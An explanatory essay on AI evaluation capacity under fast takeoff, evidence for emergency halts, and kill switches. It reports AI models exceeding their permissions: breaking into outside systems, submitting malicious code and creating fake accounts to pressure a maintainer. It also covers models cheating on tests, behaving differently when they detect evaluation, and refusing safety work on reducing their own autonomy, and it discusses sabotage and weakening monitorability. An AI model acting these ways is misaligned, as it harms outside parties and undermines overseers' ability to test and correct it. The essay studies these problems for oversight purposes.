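# What AI Evaluation Capacity Still Offers If Takeoff Is Too Fast for Warning

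## What does it mean for takeoff to be too fast for warning?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators might check whether a model can break into a computer network, how much it helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or whether it acts differently when nobody seems to be watching. Governments, independent groups and AI companies all run such tests. Evaluation capacity is what an organisation needs to run them at short notice: staff who know the systems, access to the models, software tools, records of earlier results, and working relationships with the people who build the models.

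The usual argument for funding AI evaluation capacity is that it provides early warning. A warning in this sense is a test result that reveals a dangerous ability while it is still weak, early enough for legislators, regulators and companies to respond through ordinary policy before anyone can do serious harm. If AI abilities grow over decades, one year's results can shape the next year's rules. But if they grow from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few months, officials may not have time to act on a result after reading it.

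Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Whether evaluation capacity would still be worth having in a takeoff too fast for warning is a separate question from how likely such a takeoff is, but both depend on what "too fast" means.

### Two ways to measure takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning ability far above that of the best human minds in practically every field. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of a 2019 summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff would leave humanity time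 to coordinate, while a fast one would be over before anyone could react.

Tom Davidson's measure of takeoff covers an earlier period. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

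The estimate itself is a distance divided by a speed. Davidson measures distance in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

takeoff time ≈ effective-compute gap ÷ average yearly growth in effective compute

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs about 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight orders seems plausible. If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and crossing the gap takes eight years. When the model includes AI speeding up AI research, the best guess falls to about five years. Davidson also ran the model many times with different inputs and got a median of about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and the same chance of more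 than twelve years. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson put the one-in-ten fast case at roughly four months. Superintelligence would probably follow full automation within a year. Most of these timelines count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Both clocks measure calendar time, but *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues that what matters is how much useful safety work people can do before superintelligence arrives. On this view, a short takeoff could contain plenty of work if the same advances make every researcher vastly more productive. In the extreme case, faithful simulations of well-meaning humans could keep control of a transition that lasts only days. The objection partly holds for testing, since AI agents can already run evaluations quickly. It is much weaker for warning, because legislatures, agencies and courts have to act on a warning, and AI assistance seems unlikely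 to speed them up a hundredfold.

### Why continuous progress can outrun warning

Takeoff can be too fast for early warning even without a sudden leap in ability. Davidson's model contains no leaps, and the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing it, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes little from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also distinguishes speed from discontinuity. A discontinuity lets abilities jump past existing safeguards, whereas speed denies society the time to work out a response, even when each step is small.

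Suppose a test first gives a clear signal when models are one order of magnitude of effective compute short of some dangerous ability. Continuous progress guarantees that this margin exists, but how long it lasts depends on the speed of progress. In Davidson's calculation, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year without AI assistance, which gives evaluators two years. In the best-guess scenario, it grows by four orders of magnitude in five years, which gives them about fifteen months on average, and less towards the end because progress keeps accelerating.

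An example from Davidson, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, shows how much the margin can shrink. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that each doubling is a hundred times harder by the time AI can do the research alone, so that it needs four million researcher-years. A company with enough computing power to train such an AI could run something like 100 million copies of it, and the first doubling would take around a month. At one doubling a month, a full order of magnitude takes a little over three months. That is the new margin, down from two years, even though the curve has no break.

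The numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to bottlenecks. If research has to wait for long training runs or new chip factories, most of those 100 million copies sit idle. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one possible bottleneck, that many algorithmic improvements only pay off in very large training runs, and concludes that it probably would not slow progress significantly. An older school of thought, which Astral Codex Ten associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some new kind of AI to bring a real discontinuity, much as human abilities far outran those of other apes. If that school is right, the margin could be close to zero, and no amount of testing beforehand would produce a warning.

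### The pace in late 2026

Davidson was projecting. By late 2026 there were measurements to set beside the projection, although they are harder to read than the headlines suggest.

The most discussed of them concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averaging the results.

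loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a prediction loss of about 0.99 (lower is better) and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right continuation rose only from about 37% for GPT-3.5, a fluent chatbot, to about 47% for the model that does research mathematics.

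Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, reaching the middle of that range would take about three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. Pachocki also thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

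Commentators dispute how far to trust the steeper line. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This is consistent with the observation in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on the perplexity measure despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. If gw is right, extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake. But evaluators have just as little time whether the progress that arrives within a few months is new or a backlog.

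Loss also misses a great deal. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stressed that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A flat loss curve can therefore hide fast growth in ability, as seems to have happened between 2023 and 2025. A steady curve is also a poor guide to which abilities will appear when. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had published predictions of this. That may be the more serious problem for warning, since officials can't prepare for a particular danger using a number that measures how well a model predicts text.

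AI companies' own figures also bear on Davidson's feedback loop. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more informative than the level. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

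METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by the educational organisation Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

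Others explain the doubling differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models showed a similar one-time doubling in 2024, when the company adopted large-scale reasoning training, and asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025, so the two accounts partly agree. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the forecasts on other grounds. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability at 33 times what OpenAI saw in its internal work and 41 times what Google saw.

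Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from this material. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasters disagree mostly about when takeoff will happen, and a late takeoff could still be short. Even on Erdil's numbers, a takeoff too fast for warning is likely enough to plan for.

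### Who can test AI systems, and with what access

Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the British government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Both bodies have relied on such agreements to get models from companies.

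Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, test AI systems for different risks. METR mainly studies whether they can act autonomously and speed up AI research, while London-based Apollo looks for deception and hidden goals. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in 2025 and advised against deploying that version. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments and acknowledges that they have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR is independent, but it does this work at the companies' invitation.

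Companies now invite outside evaluators to review more. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that, when testing GPT-5, the group could examine the model's written reasoning, where automated review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might mislead. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Outside evaluators also sometimes publish findings that a company's case is weak. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much.

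Anthropic let METR freely share the main conclusions about risk from its autumn assessment, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An official who needed to act on the assessment would have had to take much of it on trust.

The companies' own safety teams still see more than outside evaluators do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to narrowing this gap by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much research AI is doing.

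On September 29, 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. These commitments add deadlines and extend outside scrutiny to companies that have had less outside testing than OpenAI or Anthropic. It is not yet clear how much the auditors will test actual models.

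Testing gets harder for all of these groups the faster AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research have become harder to test as they have grown.

### The response-time test

"Too fast" can now have a more exact meaning. An intervention works only if

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to execute < time to the point of no return

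The point of no return is the moment after which human action can no longer prevent the catastrophe. The time available to respond begins when the danger first exists in some system, which may be months before outsiders see that system. Detection ends when someone notices a sign of trouble. Confirmation means ruling out a faulty test or a misread log, ideally with a second team. Then somebody with the authority to act has to decide what to do, and other people have to carry out the decision, perhaps in several companies and countries. The response time is the total time from the start of the danger to the end of these steps. Some of the steps can overlap, but a delay in any one of them can use up all the time before the point of no return.

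This sum is larger for warning than for any other use of evaluations, because warning relies on ordinary policy, where deciding and executing are slowest. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained powers to enforce it against providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. That process took more than five years, longer than Davidson's median for the entire takeoff. The White House accord was much faster, with its first deadlines three to four months after signature, but it is voluntary and covers six companies.

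Detection and confirmation also take time. METR's work inside Anthropic ran from August to October 2026, and the public report followed in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI's loss falls as far in three months as it used to in twenty-one, so even a careful assessment can be somewhat out of date when it is published.

Warning also has the earliest deadline, because by definition the response must be in place before the danger is present. The point of no return may come well after that. A dangerous model might exist inside a company for weeks before anything irreversible happens, and someone could still use an evaluation result from those weeks even though it came too late to count as a warning.

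Four other benefits of evaluation capacity might survive for that reason. Test results can supply the evidence for an emergency halt, which is an order to stop training, running or releasing a system at once. If officials have agreed in advance on what triggers a halt, they need no new law when the trigger is met. Findings from a credible independent body can make drastic action legitimate to the companies, courts and foreign governments that must cooperate with it. After an incident, such as the break-ins by AI models that several companies disclosed in 2026, evaluation staff and their records can help investigators reconstruct what the system did and why. In a crisis, trained evaluators can advise a government because they already know the systems and whom to call inside the companies.

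Speed affects each of these differently. A halt still has to get through all four steps before the point of no return, but each step must be much shorter. Legitimacy mostly affects how long people take to decide and comply, and good advisers could save hours or days at any step. An investigation can't prevent the incident it studies, so its value depends on whether people can still stop a later danger. Halts, legitimacy, advice and investigations all need staff, access and records to be in place before the emergency, because a takeoff lasting months leaves little time to recruit a team and negotiate access to a company.

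## What evidence would justify an emergency halt?

An emergency halt may stop a harmless system, so whoever orders one needs reason to think the danger outweighs the disruption. Evaluators can offer scores of a model's abilities, observations of its behavior in staged tests, and records of what it did in real incidents. Incident records bear most directly on the decision and ability scores least directly, but incident records also tend to arrive last.

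### Ability scores, staged tests and real incidents

An ability score measures what a model could do if it was asked to or set out to. A high score alone is a weak case for a halt, because a very capable model may still follow instructions and have good safeguards. Scores can also be wrong in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber ability tests, which can inflate scores, and that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how difficult a task an agent can solve.

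A low score is often more useful than a high one. If a model can't do something harmful even with generous help, there is little reason to halt it on that ground, provided it performed as well as it could.

Staged tests check whether a model would misbehave given the chance. Evaluators invent a situation, give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and watch what it does. It is hard to tell whether any misbehavior comes from the model's disposition or from a flawed scenario. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, but traced many of these cases to overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. When they made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, the sabotage rate tended to fall close to zero.

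After a real incident, nobody has to argue about whether the behaviour would occur outside a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

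Staged tests had given a milder picture of the same model. Anthropic's assessment at release rated Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment and better aligned than other developers' models. Anthropic also recorded that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, apparently aware that they were transgressive. The tests had detected the tendency, but an official reading the overall rating would have had no reason to order a halt.

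Even a real incident leaves room for argument about what the model was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July task in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, at least where the model has no good reason for the belief, because a model that attacks real targets on such grounds is dangerous whether or not it sincerely believes they are simulated.

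Incident evidence can also surface late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins at outside organisations during testing. One took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August. In a takeoff lasting months, waiting for such evidence could easily delay a halt until it was too late, so much of the case for a halt would probably have to rest on staged tests.

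### How the UK institute tested for sabotage

An AI assistant inside a company might deliberately do poor work on safety projects, and so weaken the controls on itself or on later models. This danger grows as AI does more of the research. In one of the more carefully described staged tests, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) looked for this behavior in four models from late 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

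They built a imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as it might run inside the company. A second AI model played the human user and made up the results of any software tools that the tested model called. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or, for comparison, improving its mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
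- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

Every scenario gave the model chances to do the job badly on purpose. If it refused or became suspicious, the AI playing the user could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. An AI grader then searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people read a sample of the ones it flagged.

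Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. The grader flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged transcript that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than the best possible work. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for instance with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusals are inconvenient and could become a problem if they spread through a company's safety work, but they aren't sabotage because the user can see them.

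The result is modest evidence against halting those four models. As the researchers acknowledge, a model might sabotage work only when it was very confident of not being caught, or in response to a trigger that nobody tried. They also tested a limited set of tasks, and a finding about models from 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. If officials had ordered a halt based on the grader's flags, without waiting for human readers, they would have been responding to false alarms.

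### What a positive result is worth

False alarms are a serious problem whenever the thing being looked for is rare. Suppose that one AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Most people would take a positive result from such a test as strong evidence. But Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a much lower figure than they might expect:

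chance of danger after a positive = (0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

If 100 out of 100,000 systems are dangerous, the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless systems, which is 999. So only 90 of the 1,089 flagged systems are dangerous.

Now suppose evaluators give every flagged system a second test with the same error rates, and that the two tests' errors are independent. The second test flags 81 of the 90 dangerous systems and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones. A system flagged twice therefore has an 81 in 91 chance of being dangerous, or about 89%, compared with about 8% after one flag. With an increase that large, confirmation by another team can be worth the delay even in an emergency.

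All three inputs are assumptions, and the base rate matters most. If one system in 100 is dangerous, a system that tests positive once has a 48% chance of being dangerous. If one in ten is dangerous, that chance rises to 91%. Evaluators who disagree about how common dangerous systems are can therefore interpret the same test result very differently without either being mistaken.

Real error rates are scarce. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods against models they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. At 95% confidence, three catches out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and two clean results out of two with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.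 To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, evaluators would need to test about 300 harmless models without a false alarm. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they were doing, so a real one might be harder to catch.

Evaluators can get better estimates for narrower behaviour with many examples. To measure cheating in its tests, AISI repeatedly revised an automated monitor to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already identified to see how many it missed. AISI still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

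### When a halt is worth its cost

A probability does not settle what to do. For that, officials need to compare the cost of halting with the loss that a halt would prevent if the system really is dangerous. On a simple expected-value view, they should halt when

chance of danger > cost of halt ÷ loss prevented

At a probability of 8%, a halt is justified if the loss it would prevent is more than about 12 times its cost. If pausing one model for a week costs $100 million, the prevented loss has to exceed about $1.2 billion. At 89%, the loss need only be slightly larger than the cost. Evidence well short of proof can therefore justify a halt, as long as the halt is cheap enough.

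How disruptive a halt is depends on what gets switched off. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that cutting power to one chip is very different from cutting power to a whole data centre, and that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. They suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that would stop the incident. Combined with the rule above, this supports acting in stages. A first positive result might justify suspending one model for a few days while a second team tests it, and a second positive a much longer and broader halt.

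In the example, waiting for the second test before halting any system cuts the number of needless halts from 999 to about 10, but the second test misses nine of the 90 dangerous systems flagged by the first. The other 81 keep running while the second team works. When takeoff is fast, that delay could matter more than the nine misses, which is another reason to prefer a short, narrow halt in the meantime.

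The rule assumes that the halt works. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing the loss, perhaps because someone else already has a copy of the model, the loss must be about 24 times the cost of halting, instead of 12, to justify it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down while other developers did not. If so, halting a single company has a higher cost and prevents less than it first appears to.

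In the example, a system that passes the first test still has about a one-in-9,900 chance of being dangerous, so someone who thinks the possible loss is more than 9,900 times the cost of a halt should halt the system whether it passes or fails. People who expect a misaligned system to cause human extinction may well hold this view. For them the question is whether to build such systems at all, and a single test with these error rates can't settle it. Test results change the decision only for people whose ratio of loss to cost is between 12 and 9,900, a wide range that probably includes many officials.

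### When both tests fail together

The jump from 8% to 89% assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is one reason to doubt this. A model may recognize both tests even if they have different designers and tasks, and this could affect both results.

The first test misses ten in every 100 dangerous systems. An independent second test would catch nine of those ten. But if the ten passed because they recognised the test and behaved well, and they recognise the second one too, it catches none of them. Detection rates fall as more of the dangerous models learn to do this. If a test catches only 10% of dangerous systems, it flags 10 of the 100 alongside the same 999 false alarms, so a flagged system has a 1% chance of being dangerous.

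False alarms can also coincide. A harmless model might treat both test scenarios as games and play the villain in each. Suppose one in ten of the first test's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second test. Both tests then flag about 109 harmless systems instead of 10, and the chance that a system flagged twice is dangerous drops from 89% to 43%. If half of the false alarms have a shared cause, the chance drops to 14%, and the second test adds very little.

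Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-deployment test in which, in 96% of runs, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level in a few months.

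A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%.

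In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, since the line peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured. If so, evaluators should worry more about whether a model can infer what a test measures than about whether it recognizes the test.

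An official who knew the direction and size of test awareness's effect on a model's behaviour could correct for it, but developers publish little about either. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three recent models. The company gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. It has to make that judgement again for each new model, and the judgement gets harder as models become more capable.

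More realistic tests help up to a point. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks through their imitation of Claude Code, the best model could tell the results from real use only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to spot because their subject matter was sensitive. Some of that may be unavoidable, since evaluators want to know how a model would act in high-stakes situations it has rarely, if ever, met in ordinary work.

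A second test is more useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. A staged scenario is therefore better paired with a search of the model's logs from ordinary use than with another scenario from the same toolkit, because the model has less reason to think that its everyday work is a test. Reading the model's written reasoning could provide another check, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

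### Thresholds agreed in advance

After a worrying result, people could argue about almost every number in this calculation: how common dangerous systems are, how often the test errs, how much a halt would cost and how bad the danger is. The company with the most to lose would have a strong incentive to keep arguing. Thresholds agreed in advance are meant to settle these arguments before anyone knows whose model will be affected.

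The best-known version is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place. The ability might be giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon, and the safeguards might include strong security for the model. In a later paper on "tripwire" abilities, Karnofsky (2024) describes the accompanying promise to delay deployment if necessary. Several companies have built safety frameworks along these lines, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a prominent example.

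These commitments give ability scores more weight than they would deserve alone. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, but a high score together with missing safeguards may be enough to stop its release. A threshold for the model's behaviour would need to draw on staged tests or incidents. It might require a company to suspend a model if two teams using different methods both find sabotage and people reading the transcripts confirm it. Officials with the legal power to order a halt would then only have to establish whether this had happened, without deciding what counts as sufficient evidence.

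Without a threshold, concern can grow for a long time without leading to any particular action. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). It's hard to know what evidence would show that this time had run out.

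Critics reply that thresholds are vague when it matters, and that companies change them. There is evidence for both complaints. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are scientifically sound, but an agreed threshold was supposed to deal with such problems beforehand.

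The larger case is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic justified the revision by citing competition and a bad incentive created by the old policy. According to GovAI, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

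Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, defends them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He says they were meant to build common knowledge about whether AI systems were becoming dangerous, and he hoped that governments would treat company practice as a floor for regulation if there was the political will. In the comments, one reader objects that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to, but grants that Karnofsky's statements had been consistent. Another disputes that they were consistent, pointing out that Karnofsky wrote the paper on if-then commitments.

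A more general reply is that early thresholds were always going to need revision. A December 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment compares company frameworks to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that developers release to find out what is wrong with it. Waiting for thresholds backed by unassailable research might mean having none in time. This is a reasonable defence of changing a threshold after a test has become obsolete or a safeguard has improved. It is much less convincing when a company changes a threshold because meeting it has become expensive, since that is when a halt would be needed.

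The bad incentive that Anthropic identified arises because the same company runs the test, interprets the result and bears the losses from a halt. Softening the thresholds removes this incentive, but it also removes most of their value in an emergency. The alternative is to have outside evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and to require that any change to the thresholds be made publicly and before the next model is tested. Developers could still dispute the evidence, but only under rules they had accepted before seeing it.

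## Could a halt be ordered and carried out in time?

An agreed threshold can settle what counts as enough evidence, but officials with excellent evidence could still act too late. Somebody needs the legal right to stop the system, and somebody else, usually a private company, needs the technical means to do it. Most of the "kill switch" powers that politicians discuss do not exist yet. Bills in Congress and recommendations in California would create them, while the British government has declined to. The European Union has a narrower power over which models companies may offer there.

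### Matching the measure to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare AI kill switches with the emergency systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect a hazardous condition. Refinery engineers know beforehand which reading means danger and which equipment to stop, but officials trying to halt an AI system may know neither. They could act on the chips and buildings used to run a model, the network that connects it, or the software people use to access it. A different organisation may control each of these, and not necessarily the company that developed the model.

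An order therefore has to match what officials know about the incident to a particular measure. In CSET's account, that may mean answering these questions:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- Which measure, or combination of measures, would stop it with the least disruption?
- Who controls that measure, and how can officials reach them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Whether a halt could be ordered and carried out in time depends heavily on the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that user's internet address or access to the model without interrupting service for anyone else. If an agent has left a closed environment without its operator noticing, a halt may require several broader measures at once, and more organisations have to coordinate.

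Transcripts are usually the best guide to where an incident comes from. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Reuters). The victim of such an attack may see only an intruder, but whoever holds the transcript can see which model it was, what task it had and which other systems it reached. But somebody has to read the transcript first. Anthropic took months to find its January break-in, and nobody could have ordered a halt over it during that time.

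Evaluators can also find out whether a partial shutdown would be enough. They might run a copy of the model without internet access, or without a particular tool, and see whether the dangerous behaviour persists. If it stops, the company can remove that access or tool and keep the model running. This also takes less evidence to justify than a full halt, because it disrupts less. A team that already has a test environment could probably make this comparison within a day or so, while a new team would have to build one first.

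Testers are less likely to know who can shut a model down. METR and AISI deal with developers regularly, but a model may run on a cloud provider's chips in a third company's building, and testers have little reason to know the people in charge there. Somebody has to compile a list of those contacts before an emergency, and the work is dull enough that it could easily go undone.

Anyone can check that a public service has halted by trying to use it. When a company runs a model internally, outsiders need the company's records of which copies are running and how much computing power they use. They also need to know what normal use looked like, so evaluators have to start collecting these records before anything goes wrong.

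### The AI Kill Switch Act

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. According to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that the bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day.

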